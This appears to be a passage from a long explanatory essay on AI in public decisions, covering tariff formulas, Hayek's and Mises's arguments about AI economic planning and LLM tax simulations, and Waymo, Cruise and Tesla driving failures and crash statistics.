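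The day after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would challenge it, according to *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026). The plaintiffs already had a related appeal under way. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, said that appeal concerned the closure of the endowment's offices and programmes.

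### Did a chatbot write the tariff formula?

The evidence of AI use is much weaker for the tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025. The administration called them "reciprocal", and they were supposed to respond to other countries' trade barriers. Confino (2025), in *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated through a simple math formula*, explained how the government set the rates:

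tariff rate = ½ × (US trade deficit with the country / US imports from the country)

The US had a trade deficit of $235.6 billion with the European Union and imported $605.8 billion of its goods. Dividing the deficit by the imports gives about 39%, and half of that is about 19%, which the government rounded up to a 20% tariff. The minimum tariff was 10%.

The formula is based on the US trade deficit with each country, not on that country's trade barriers. Suppose a country has no tariffs, sells the US $10 billion of goods and buys $4 billion. Its rate would be half of 6/10, or 30%. A country with high tariffs and balanced trade would get 10%. The US trade representative's office defended the shortcut by saying that calculating the effect of every country's policies separately would be "complex, if not impossible". But a deficit can have many causes besides trade barriers, such as Taiwan's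 large sales of computer chips to the US.

People soon noticed that chatbots suggested a similar formula. Dawn's *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's* (2025) describes a test by the technology site The Verge, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for "an easy way" to set tariffs that would eliminate each bilateral trade deficit. All four suggested the same basic method, and Grok and Claude also suggested halving the result. The chatbots warned about drawbacks, some more seriously than others, and Gemini explained at length how the approach could backfire.

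The resemblance is weak evidence that officials used a chatbot. The Verge based its wording partly on the government's own, and a request for an easy way to eliminate each deficit leaves few obvious answers besides dividing the deficit by imports. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that officials used AI. If officials would have chosen this formula 90% of the time with AI and 60% of the time without it, seeing the formula should raise that estimate only to

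(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

The percentages are made up, but with other percentages too, the estimate would rise only slightly if people could easily have found the formula themselves. The Verge said it didn't know whether officials had used AI. Saved prompts or testimony could answer that question, as they did in the humanities case.

The formula would be just as poor a measure of trade barriers if an economist had written it by hand. It was at least easy to check, and the journalist James Surowiecki worked it out from the published rates and posted it within about two hours of the announcement.

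### What a sound review would have needed

A sound review would have started by having several experienced officials separately apply the criterion to the same set of, say, 50 contracts or grants. If they had often disagreed, the criterion would have needed more work before anyone gave it to a model. Lawyers would also have needed to confirm that the agency could lawfully cancel spending on that basis.

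The system would then have needed the full contract or application, with values taken from official databases. For each recommendation, it should have quoted the passage it relied on, so that a reviewer could find it quickly. It would also have needed a way to report that the file didn't contain enough information.

Reviewers could have checked the results by reading a random sample of the flagged contracts without seeing the system's verdicts. If the true error rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors. A sample with no errors would therefore be good evidence that the rate was below 3%, although there could still be up to 60 mistakes among 2,000 flagged contracts. Reviewers should also have sampled contracts that the system didn't flag, to find out what it missed.

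A person would need to read every flagged contract before the department cancelled it. Lavingia said 30 days was too short to review 90,000 contracts by hand, and he was probably right. But about 13 people could read 2,000 flagged contracts in a month, spending an hour on each. The deadline was a reason to automate the first sort, but it left enough time for people to read the flagged contracts carefully.

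The person with legal authority to decide also has to know how the system reached its recommendations and be able to reject them. The endowment's chairs accepted more than 90% of the advisory council's recommendations, but experts had assessed each proposal first. If the decision is to end funding, recipients should get the specific reason and a chance to correct it before the money stops.

AI might do more good where it helps people receive public money sooner. In March 2025, a senior VA official proposed using AI and other automation to speed up disability claims, which took 130 days on average. A small pilot had led to decisions on 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and the official wanted to raise that share to 30% and beyond. These figures don't show whether the decisions were right. To check, experienced staff could decide a sample of the same claims again without seeing the first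 result. Until then, the VA could let the system approve only the clearest claims and leave every refusal to a person, so that a veteran doesn't lose a benefit because of an unchecked mistake.

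## Planning an economy

Some people have proposed using AI to help run a whole economy. That could mean any of three jobs. An AI system could forecast figures such as next year's unemployment. It could choose a policy, such as an income tax rate, while people still decide for themselves where to work and what to buy. Or it could allocate goods without markets, deciding how much steel each factory gets and what the factory makes from it.

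Forecasting an economy, setting taxes and allocating goods require different amounts of knowledge. A forecaster can often manage with national totals, because errors about individual households partly cancel out. To choose a tax rate, a planner also has to know how people will respond to it. To allocate steel, the planner has to know what every possible user could do with another tonne. Researchers have tested AI forecasting and tax-setting in simulations, while people have argued about allocation for more than a century.

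### Why Mises and Hayek expected planning to fail

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist planner couldn't tell an efficient plan from a wasteful one. Suppose a planner can build a bridge from steel or from concrete. The better choice depends on what else people could do with the steel, the cement and the workers' time. In a market, a builder can roughly compare the options by price because other buyers are bidding for the same things. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises Mises's premise that real prices for capital goods, such as steel and machinery, can form only if private owners trade them, which can't happen if the state owns every factory.

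Friedrich Hayek added an argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), based on the premise that economic knowledge is dispersed. A shipper knows which steamer has a half-empty hold this week, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Nobody knows all such facts, and many would be out of date before they reached a planner. Prices let people benefit from one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know why the price rose.

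Hayek also argued that much of this knowledge can't go into statistics. An official compiling them has to lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and a buyer's decision may depend on those differences. Some knowledge is hard even to put into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower but couldn't list the cues.

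Another premise is that trading creates knowledge. Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, but the company launched the Walkman in 1979 and people bought it. Cosmos Institute argues that better surveys wouldn't have helped, since people came to want a Walkman partly because it existed. A planner would have had no demand to measure before the launch.

Hayek's argument allows some planning. He described competition as planning by many separate people, and he accepted that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But he argued that when local conditions change, the "man on the spot" should decide what to do.

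### The replies from Lange, Cockshott and Cottrell

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied to Mises in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. It would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up, much as a market does. In a later essay, which Cosmos Institute quotes, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and argued that a computer could solve the equations almost instantly.

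In 1962, Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to plan the Soviet economy. It would have cost more than $1 trillion in today's money. The authorities refused to pay for it, so the fact that it was never built is little evidence of whether it would have worked.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell updated Lange's case. In their scheme, shops charge whatever price clears the shelves, and planners make more of any product that sells for more than the labour time needed to make it. A computer works out what each product requires through repeated approximations. Suppose people want 100 tonnes of steel, and making each tonne uses up 0.1 tonnes of steel. The plan needs 100 tonnes, plus 10 to make those, plus 1 to make the 10, and so on, which comes to about 111.

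This takes far less work than solving every equation exactly. With 10 million products, the standard exact method takes roughly 10 million cubed, or 10^21, steps. If each product has 100 direct inputs and 20 rounds are enough, the approximation takes

10 million × 100 × 20 = 2 × 10^10 steps,

which a laptop can do in under a minute.

A lack of computing power is therefore no longer a good objection to planning. But the calculation starts from a table of what each product needs, and Hayek asked how a planner could fill in that table. If a bakery could save flour by using a different oven, but nobody has tried it, the table will overstate how much flour the bakery needs, and the computer will base its plan on that figure. Managers may also have reasons to lie. If they expect this year's output to become next year's minimum target, they can make that target easier to meet by hiding spare capacity.

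### Can AI collect what people know?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and by letting the headquarters process much more data at once. A shopkeeper might once have known best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's systems can now find such patterns in sales records.

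They develop the argument with a model of a company that has a headquarters and N local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If headquarters can't obtain the managers' knowledge, the company does better when managers own their cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If headquarters can obtain it, central ownership is more efficient whenever

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

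Here K is the number of cafés that headquarters can process, and λ is how many times as valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the café with others. α is the fraction of the effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 4.8 times as valuable to meet the condition if headquarters can process only 25 cafés. If AI lets it process all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

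The evidence so far comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to instruct each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of US retail rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Much of that rise came before modern AI, and computers were probably not its only cause.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move away from headquarters. A franchise's head office has its own hard-to-copy knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while many local routines are already in the franchise manual. With AI, an independent café owner could forecast demand and manage stock in ways that once required a large company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect the benefits of coordination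 to favour centralisation when local decisions depend heavily on one another.

Goldfarb also has doubts about drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of a company, and they seem justified. The model compares ways to divide ownership inside a company that still buys and sells in a market. Walmart can tell whether a delivery route is profitable because fuel, lorries and drivers have prices that other buyers and sellers helped to set. A planner that owned every company could have all of Walmart's data and still lack those prices. It could calculate substitute prices, but they would be only as good as its table of what each product needs. Mises's objection therefore still applies even if AI overcomes much of Hayek's.

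The premise about unspoken knowledge has weakened the most. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory can't replace, and software now drives cars. Cosmos Institute replies that driving takes place in a narrow physical setting, while a bank manager has to interpret people. But a model trained on thousands of loan meetings and their outcomes might still learn many of the manager's cues. Predicting demand for a product that nobody has sold would be much harder.

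### Who controls the planner

Even a planner with perfect information could do terrible things. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made this objection in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, using the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and did not miscalculate. He used what he knew to take as much grain from the region as possible, and a better planning system might have helped him take more.

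This objection concerns a ruler's incentives and power, so making the system more accurate can't resolve it. Private ownership of AI doesn't fully resolve it either. Acemoglu warns that most people could get their information from a model that one or two companies control, and he favours regulation to keep power dispersed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who share part of this worry, warn that economic centralisation could give large firms more political influence and leave people with less reason to invest in their own skills.

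### When a forecast changes what it predicts

Forecasting seems safer than allocating goods, but people react to forecasts. Suppose a government publishes a forecast of a flour shortage, in thousands of tonnes, and shoppers respond by stockpiling:

shortage = 2 + ½ × forecast

A forecast of 2 produces a shortage of 3. If the government raises its forecast to 3, the shortage becomes 3.5, and if it then raises its forecast to 3.5, the shortage becomes 3.75. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 4, where the forecast would match the shortage.

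If each extra tonne in the forecast instead adds 1.5 tonnes to the shortage, correcting the forecast to match the last shortage makes the next error larger. A forecast of 2 tonnes produces a shortage of 5, a forecast of 5 produces 9.5, and a forecast of 9.5 produces 16.25. Each error is 1.5 times as large as the one before, so the forecasts never settle. The same thing happens whenever an extra tonne in the forecast adds more than one tonne to the shortage.

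A forecast can also be accurate and harmful. In the milder case, the shortage would have been 2 if the government had published nothing and nobody had stockpiled. Publishing the forecast of 4 doubled the shortage, but the forecast would still get a perfect score for accuracy. Computer scientists call this problem *performative prediction*. They distinguish a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it from one that leads to the best outcome.

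The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, raises a similar concern about policy. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new policy changes what people expect and therefore how they behave, so patterns in old data may stop holding. Suppose car sales jumped in the last recession because the government offered a surprise discount. If the government then promises a discount in every recession, people will put off buying a car as soon as a recession looks likely. A forecast based on the old data would show sales rising when they were about to fall.

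Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical measure becomes less reliable once people use it for control. If a planner pays bakeries by the loaf, they can bake smaller loaves. The count of loaves is still correct, but it no longer shows how much bread people have, and a planner that maximises it is pursuing the wrong objective.

Collecting more of the same data can't solve these problems, because the behaviour that matters begins only after the forecast, policy or target is introduced. A government can learn more by trying a policy in a few regions first, but people may respond differently to a trial they expect to end.

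### Letting a language model set taxes

Economists already have formulas for choosing tax rates. For the highest earners, one by Emmanuel Saez gives a rate of

1 / (1 + a × e)

where a describes how incomes are spread at the top and e measures how strongly earnings respond to tax. If a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 67%. If e is really 0.5, it is 50%. The difficulty is that e can change with the tax, for instance if a higher rate makes it worth paying for a better accountant.

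In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model search for good tax rates by trial and error. One copy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B set income taxes for 100 simulated workers. The workers ran on the same model, had skills based on US census data and chose how many hours to work. Social welfare, measured with extra weight on people with low incomes, was 93% higher under the AI planner's taxes than under US federal rates. It was 114% higher under a schedule based on Saez's approach, but the researchers found that schedule by modifying the AI planner's solution.

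Some of the 93% gain may have come from taxes that the simulated workers liked more, so they didn't necessarily become 93% richer. Each worker also judged whether the taxes were satisfactory, and the researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that taxes one bracket out of line would halve that worker's utility.

The experiment gives better evidence about how often to change taxes. The planner reached less than 65% of the best possible welfare when a tax year lasted 8 or 16 steps, and 90% when it lasted 128. In the short years, it was judging each set of taxes before workers had finished adjusting to the previous one. The planner had roughly 40 tax years in each case, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference.

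The researchers also let workers elect the planner, which gave them some control but didn't protect the minority. In a test with three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model set taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months. The model scored higher than Saez's method, US federal tax rates and no tax at all on a measure that multiplied equality by productivity. But its only stated goal was to build the society it considered "best for society", so it had to decide how much productivity to give up for equality, a choice voters and politicians normally argue about.

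The score also measured "productivity" by the households' average wealth, which the published formula doesn't correct for inflation. Under TaxAgent, inflation was about 8% a year, enough to double prices in nine years, so measured productivity could have risen even if households produced no more. This may have favoured TaxAgent over Saez's method, which had the lowest inflation.

### A simulated US economy

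The Economic World Model relies more on real data. Mi and colleagues trained neural networks on a US household survey from 2014–2018 to predict how people change their spending and working hours. The model then uses standard economic equations to turn those predictions into national totals. In data from 2020–2024, the predicted and actual distributions of household spending overlapped by 94.9%. The model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were all within 0.8% of the actual figures.

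Predicting a distribution is easier than predicting what each household will do, because the distribution stays the same if a model swaps its predictions for two households. The reported errors imply that the networks explained only about 22% of the variation in how individual households changed their spending, and about 11% for working hours. A tax policy works by changing such decisions, so these figures matter more to a policymaker than the 94.9%.

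The model also failed to forecast the fall in output in 2020, but nothing in its economic data pointed to a pandemic. When the researchers added a one-year cut in working hours, simulated output fell and then grew by 5.2% in 2021, while actual growth was 6.1%. The model may therefore be better at estimating the effects of a known shock than at predicting one.

Most such "what if" estimates are impossible to check. Mi and colleagues asked what would have happened if the US government had borrowed much more after 2014. Their model predicted that output would rise by about 0.1%, while an established economic model predicted a fall of about 0.5%. The government didn't borrow that much, so no data can show which prediction is right.

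The researchers then let a DeepSeek language model try out tax policies in the simulated economy before choosing one. In a scenario with an epidemic, GDP in 2025 was 10.29% higher than when the model chose without trying them. But the researchers measured GDP in the same simulation the model had used to compare policies. If that simulation exaggerates how much more people work when taxes fall, the model will choose lower taxes and still get a higher score. Testing the chosen policies in a different economic simulation would have been more convincing.

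The results also depended heavily on the choice of goal, because the planner succeeded at each one it was given. When the goal was a larger pension fund, the planner chose an average contribution rate of 17.5% with access to the simulation and 9.4% without it. With access, the fund ended up 87% larger, but GDP was 2.5% lower. When the goal was social welfare, the welfare score rose by 34% and GDP fell by 11%.

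### A town whose agents barely spend

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. Language models made decisions for both households and businesses. The agents worked, shopped and ran businesses, and they could set prices and wages.

When twelve times as many tourists arrived, business revenue grew 4.6-fold, but total wages hardly changed. The agents also changed the prices of only about 0.3% of menu items. In a typical run, they used the price-setting tool about 18 times in 28,000 actions. The researchers didn't test whether a simple reminder that owners could raise wages would have led them to do so.

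The researchers also gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. About 13 simulated days later, those agents still held 96.7% of the money. Two estimates put the share spent at 3.3% and 4.0%, and neither was clearly different from zero. Real households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall, but studies often follow them for months, so a longer simulation might have narrowed the gap. However, GPT-5.2's retirement advice also leaned towards saving, so excessive caution may not be limited to the models in this town.

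Such agents could badly mislead a government that used them to test a policy. Suppose it plans to spend $10 billion on construction. The people it pays spend a share m of their new income, the people who receive that money spend the same share, and so on. Total spending is the original amount multiplied by

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

The multiplier is 1.04 when m is 3.5% and 1.54 when m is 35%. The simulated economy would therefore produce $10.4 billion of spending where real people would produce $15.4 billion.

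The difference is larger for a $10 billion cash grant, because the grant adds to demand only when recipients spend it. The simulated agents would add about $0.4 billion and real people about $5.4 billion. A minister who trusted the simulation might reject a grant that would have worked, or make it far too large and cause inflation. The formula leaves out taxes, imports and price rises, so the real multiplier could be quite different, but the simulation would still start from the wrong spending behaviour.

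Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, another fairly small open language model, lowered median wealth by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, although only six pairs of runs tested this. The correlation between agents' starting and final wealth rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, which suggests that hardly anyone moved up or down. It was 0.75 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks.

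A government could guard against some of these failures by first giving simulated households a tax rebate whose real effects economists have already studied. If the simulated response is far from the real one, the simulation isn't ready to test a new policy. A close match would be encouraging, but by the Lucas critique, the households might still respond unrealistically to a policy nobody has tried.

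### What better models could and couldn't fix

Better models could make simulated households spend more like real ones, predict individual responses more accurately, and learn more of what people know but can't explain. Current models' weaknesses in these areas may not last, so they are a poor reason to reject AI planning permanently.

Feedback is harder to remove. A better model might estimate in advance how strongly shoppers will react to a forecast of a flour shortage. If the reaction is mild, the government could publish a forecast that will still be right after shoppers react to it. But when each tonne in the forecast adds 1.5 tonnes to the shortage, the shortage will always exceed the forecast. The government would then have to weaken the reaction, for example by limiting how much flour each person can buy.

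A planner also can't replace trials with calculation. An AI planner could invent a product as new as the Walkman, but it would have to offer it for sale to find out whether people wanted it, as Sony did. If it ran thousands of such trials and let buyers refuse, it would have rebuilt part of a market. It would still lack independent rivals who could risk their own money on an idea that the planner had turned down.

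Better predictions cannot settle what the planner should aim for or who should control it. A model can estimate that a larger pension fund would cost 2.5% of GDP, but people about to retire and people who have just started work may disagree about whether that is worthwhile. A better model would also help a ruler who wants to seize a region's grain.

The case for using AI is much stronger for forecasting and for comparing policies than for replacing markets. A government can withdraw a bad forecast or repeal a bad tax, although some of the damage may remain. If it abolished the markets for steel and machinery, it would also lose the prices it could have used to tell whether its plan was wasting steel and machinery.

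## Driving a car without a driver

A driverless car can injure someone less than a second after a wrong decision, before anyone could review the decision or undo it the way a government can repeal a bad tax. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest operator of driverless taxis in the US. It gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

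A driverless car perceives the road through cameras and other sensors, predicts what other people will do, plans a path and speed, and then steers, accelerates or brakes. If it can't continue safely, it falls back on something simpler, such as stopping or asking a person for help.

Much of the public evidence about failures comes from recall reports, which companies must file with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A robotaxi recall is usually a software update. The company writes the report itself and may explain the cause in a single sentence.

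### Perceiving a closed road

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs, so they planned routes as if the road were open.

These closures were scheduled in advance, so Waymo could have sent the cars this information before they set off. It later improved how it handles planned closures and how well its software recognises construction zones. Advance information helps even if a car misses a sign, but not when a road crew puts out cones at short notice.

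### Predicting what people will do

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* notes that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The car's sensors could not see through the SUV, but its software could have inferred from the surroundings that a child might appear and slowed the car.

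Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that in its computer model an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison measures how quickly a driver reacts once the child appears, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there. NHTSA's investigation was still open in November.

In another failure, a Waymo car was following a police officer's traffic directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally assume that an officer hidden by a passing truck was still there and that the last signal still applied. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November and filed a recall two weeks later.

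### Planning and acting

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. If the priorities were wrong, better sensors alone would not have kept the cars out.

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because of another planning problem. Cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again too early. Waymo reported no resulting collisions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. But according to Claims Journal, most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked.

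A car can also perceive a danger correctly but respond too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) doesn't establish whether the car planned the wrong response or failed to carry out the right one. Also on 20 April, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The restriction works even if the software misjudges the water, as long as the weather forecasts and maps are right.

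### Two freeway fixes and a ban

Waymo stopped freeway rides after the May incidents, updated its software and began returning to freeways in late June. In the autumn, its cars drove into closed lanes again.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October – 6 November | Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the risk |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 |
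| 10 November | A car drives onto the shoulder to try to pass police who are holding back traffic |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo announces a pause in freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files recalls for closed lanes and for manual traffic control |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo's nationwide freeway pause also covers Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), but city rides continue.

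By 30 November, Waymo still had no permanent fix for closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recalls appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo said that none of the autumn entries caused a collision or injury.

The two freeway recalls describe 24 entries, 15 of which happened on three days. This clustering is a sign of correlated failure, because the cars share the same software.

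The entries were also rare. The company gives half a million rides a week, so eleven entries in 40 days is fewer than four per million rides, though the rate per freeway ride must be higher. A test of several thousand rides could easily have missed the problem.

### When the fallback makes things worse

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

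The software made the car pull over, which is often sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road. Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and hadn't detected the woman under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them still after a crash like this. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the DMV said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

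Tesla's Autopilot could steer and control speed, but the driver had to watch the road and take over when necessary. In a long investigation that closed in April 2024, NHTSA identified 467 crashes, at least 13 of them fatal, in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a role. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

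NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for how much the system let them do. The system's competence may have contributed to this failure of oversight, because after hundreds of uneventful miles, a driver has little reason to expect the next few seconds to need their full attention. Tesla had already recalled over two million cars to strengthen the checks, but NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether that was enough.

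### One power cut and 1,593 stoppages

When its software has low confidence, a Waymo car can also fall back on sending a question to a remote human assistant, who answers while the car continues to drive itself. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m. that day, requests for confirmation began to arrive much faster than usual. Cars waited at junctions for answers, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

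In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Waymo initially tried to keep the number confidential.

At a city hearing reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants. That can be enough if cars need help at different times. Suppose each of the 829 cars has a 2% chance of sending a request in any given minute, and each request takes a minute to answer. If the requests are independent, about 17 arrive each minute, and there are rarely more than 30. If a power cut raises the chance to 10% for every car, about 83 arrive each minute. Seventy assistants can't answer them all, even if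 they take no requests from other cities.

The percentages are invented, but they show why months of fast answers could give false confidence. The backlog also made itself worse, because waiting cars added to congestion and some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that such blockages are hard to clear if remote assistants deal with each car separately, because one car may have to move before another can.

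Stopping kept individual cars from entering a junction when they shouldn't, but it put other people at risk. The SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, found that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo's emergency line, which was meant to help clear the cars, was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

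Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A company could improve its driving software and still have too few assistants for an emergency. But management failures and software faults are hard to separate completely here, because the software determined how often cars requested confirmation.

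Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars don't need to request help at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests. These changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could block roads and cause cars to send thousands of different requests at once.

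California adopted stricter rules in April 2026. Companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A useful test of compliance would be to place dozens of emergency calls while hundreds of cars are sending requests for help.

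### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Despite these incidents, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's 2026 article. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Rivers reports that Waymo found 95% fewer serious crashes.

In Waymo's published method, its researchers start with the crashes the company must report to NHTSA and divide them by its driverless miles. For human drivers, they use police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They count crashes regardless of fault and give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most.

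They also adjust for crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA has estimated to be about 32% of injury crashes. If Waymo has 18 injury crashes for every 100 among human drivers, it has 82% fewer. If police recorded only 68 of those 100, Waymo still has 1 − 18/68 ≈ 74% fewer without the adjustment.

Waymo's staff carry out the analysis, though some earlier versions passed peer review and the company publishes crash data that others can check. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police reports and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Because the two measures agree, the gap is less likely to come from how Waymo counts crashes, but Waymo was involved in both studies.

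Outside experts disagree about how much the record proves. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who examined data from 127 million miles of driving, argued in the New York Times in 2025 that if these were the results of a medical trial, the benefit would be large enough for doctors to stop the trial early because the treatment works. Koopman has warned that Waymo's injury record doesn't show that its cars cause fewer deaths. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be only about three deaths in 270 million miles of human driving, too few for a reliable comparison.

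The human average also includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at their phones, so a robotaxi's advantage over a sober taxi driver is probably smaller. Waymo's earlier studies covered city streets, not freeways, so their results may not apply to the service that California banned.

### How a safer fleet can fail at something easy

A low crash rate can hide a serious weakness if the weakness rarely matters. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves an unusual situation, such as a closed lane, in which a robotaxi is 100 times as likely as a person to cause an injury. On all other miles, its injury rate is 18% of a human driver's. Its overall rate is then

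0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.19,

or 19% of the human rate. The fleet still has 81% fewer injury crashes. The unusual situation would have to be about 8,200 times as dangerous for the robotaxi as for a person before the fleet lost its whole advantage.

People and software also fail for different reasons. Software doesn't get tired or drunk, which prevents many ordinary crashes. But a person who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones can still work out that someone put them there to keep cars away from workers. In unfamiliar conditions, software may lack this general understanding or fail to apply it.

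This arithmetic supports letting the fleet operate, because an average over every mile already includes the rare failures. Yet an injury rate leaves out some harm, such as the delay to an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car, which doesn't count as a crash. Past miles also can't include a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and this omission matters more for a fleet that can fail all at once. The people at risk may also not be the ones who benefit. A road worker gains little from safer taxi rides elsewhere and has no say in whether a robotaxi enters the closure.

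Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a safe vehicle must also obey legal and ethical constraints and stay within its own operating limits. On this view, a good average safety record doesn't excuse driving through a road closure. But applying this standard too strictly could keep a fleet off the road because of a rare fault while human drivers keep injuring far more people.

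Regulators should probably use a fleet's average safety record to decide whether it may operate at all, and its rare failures to decide where and under what conditions. California followed this pattern when it ordered Waymo off freeways but let it stay on city streets. Some passengers will now travel by freeway with a human driver, who may be more dangerous. But without a separate freeway crash record, the 82% figure is weak evidence that lifting the ban would prevent injuries.

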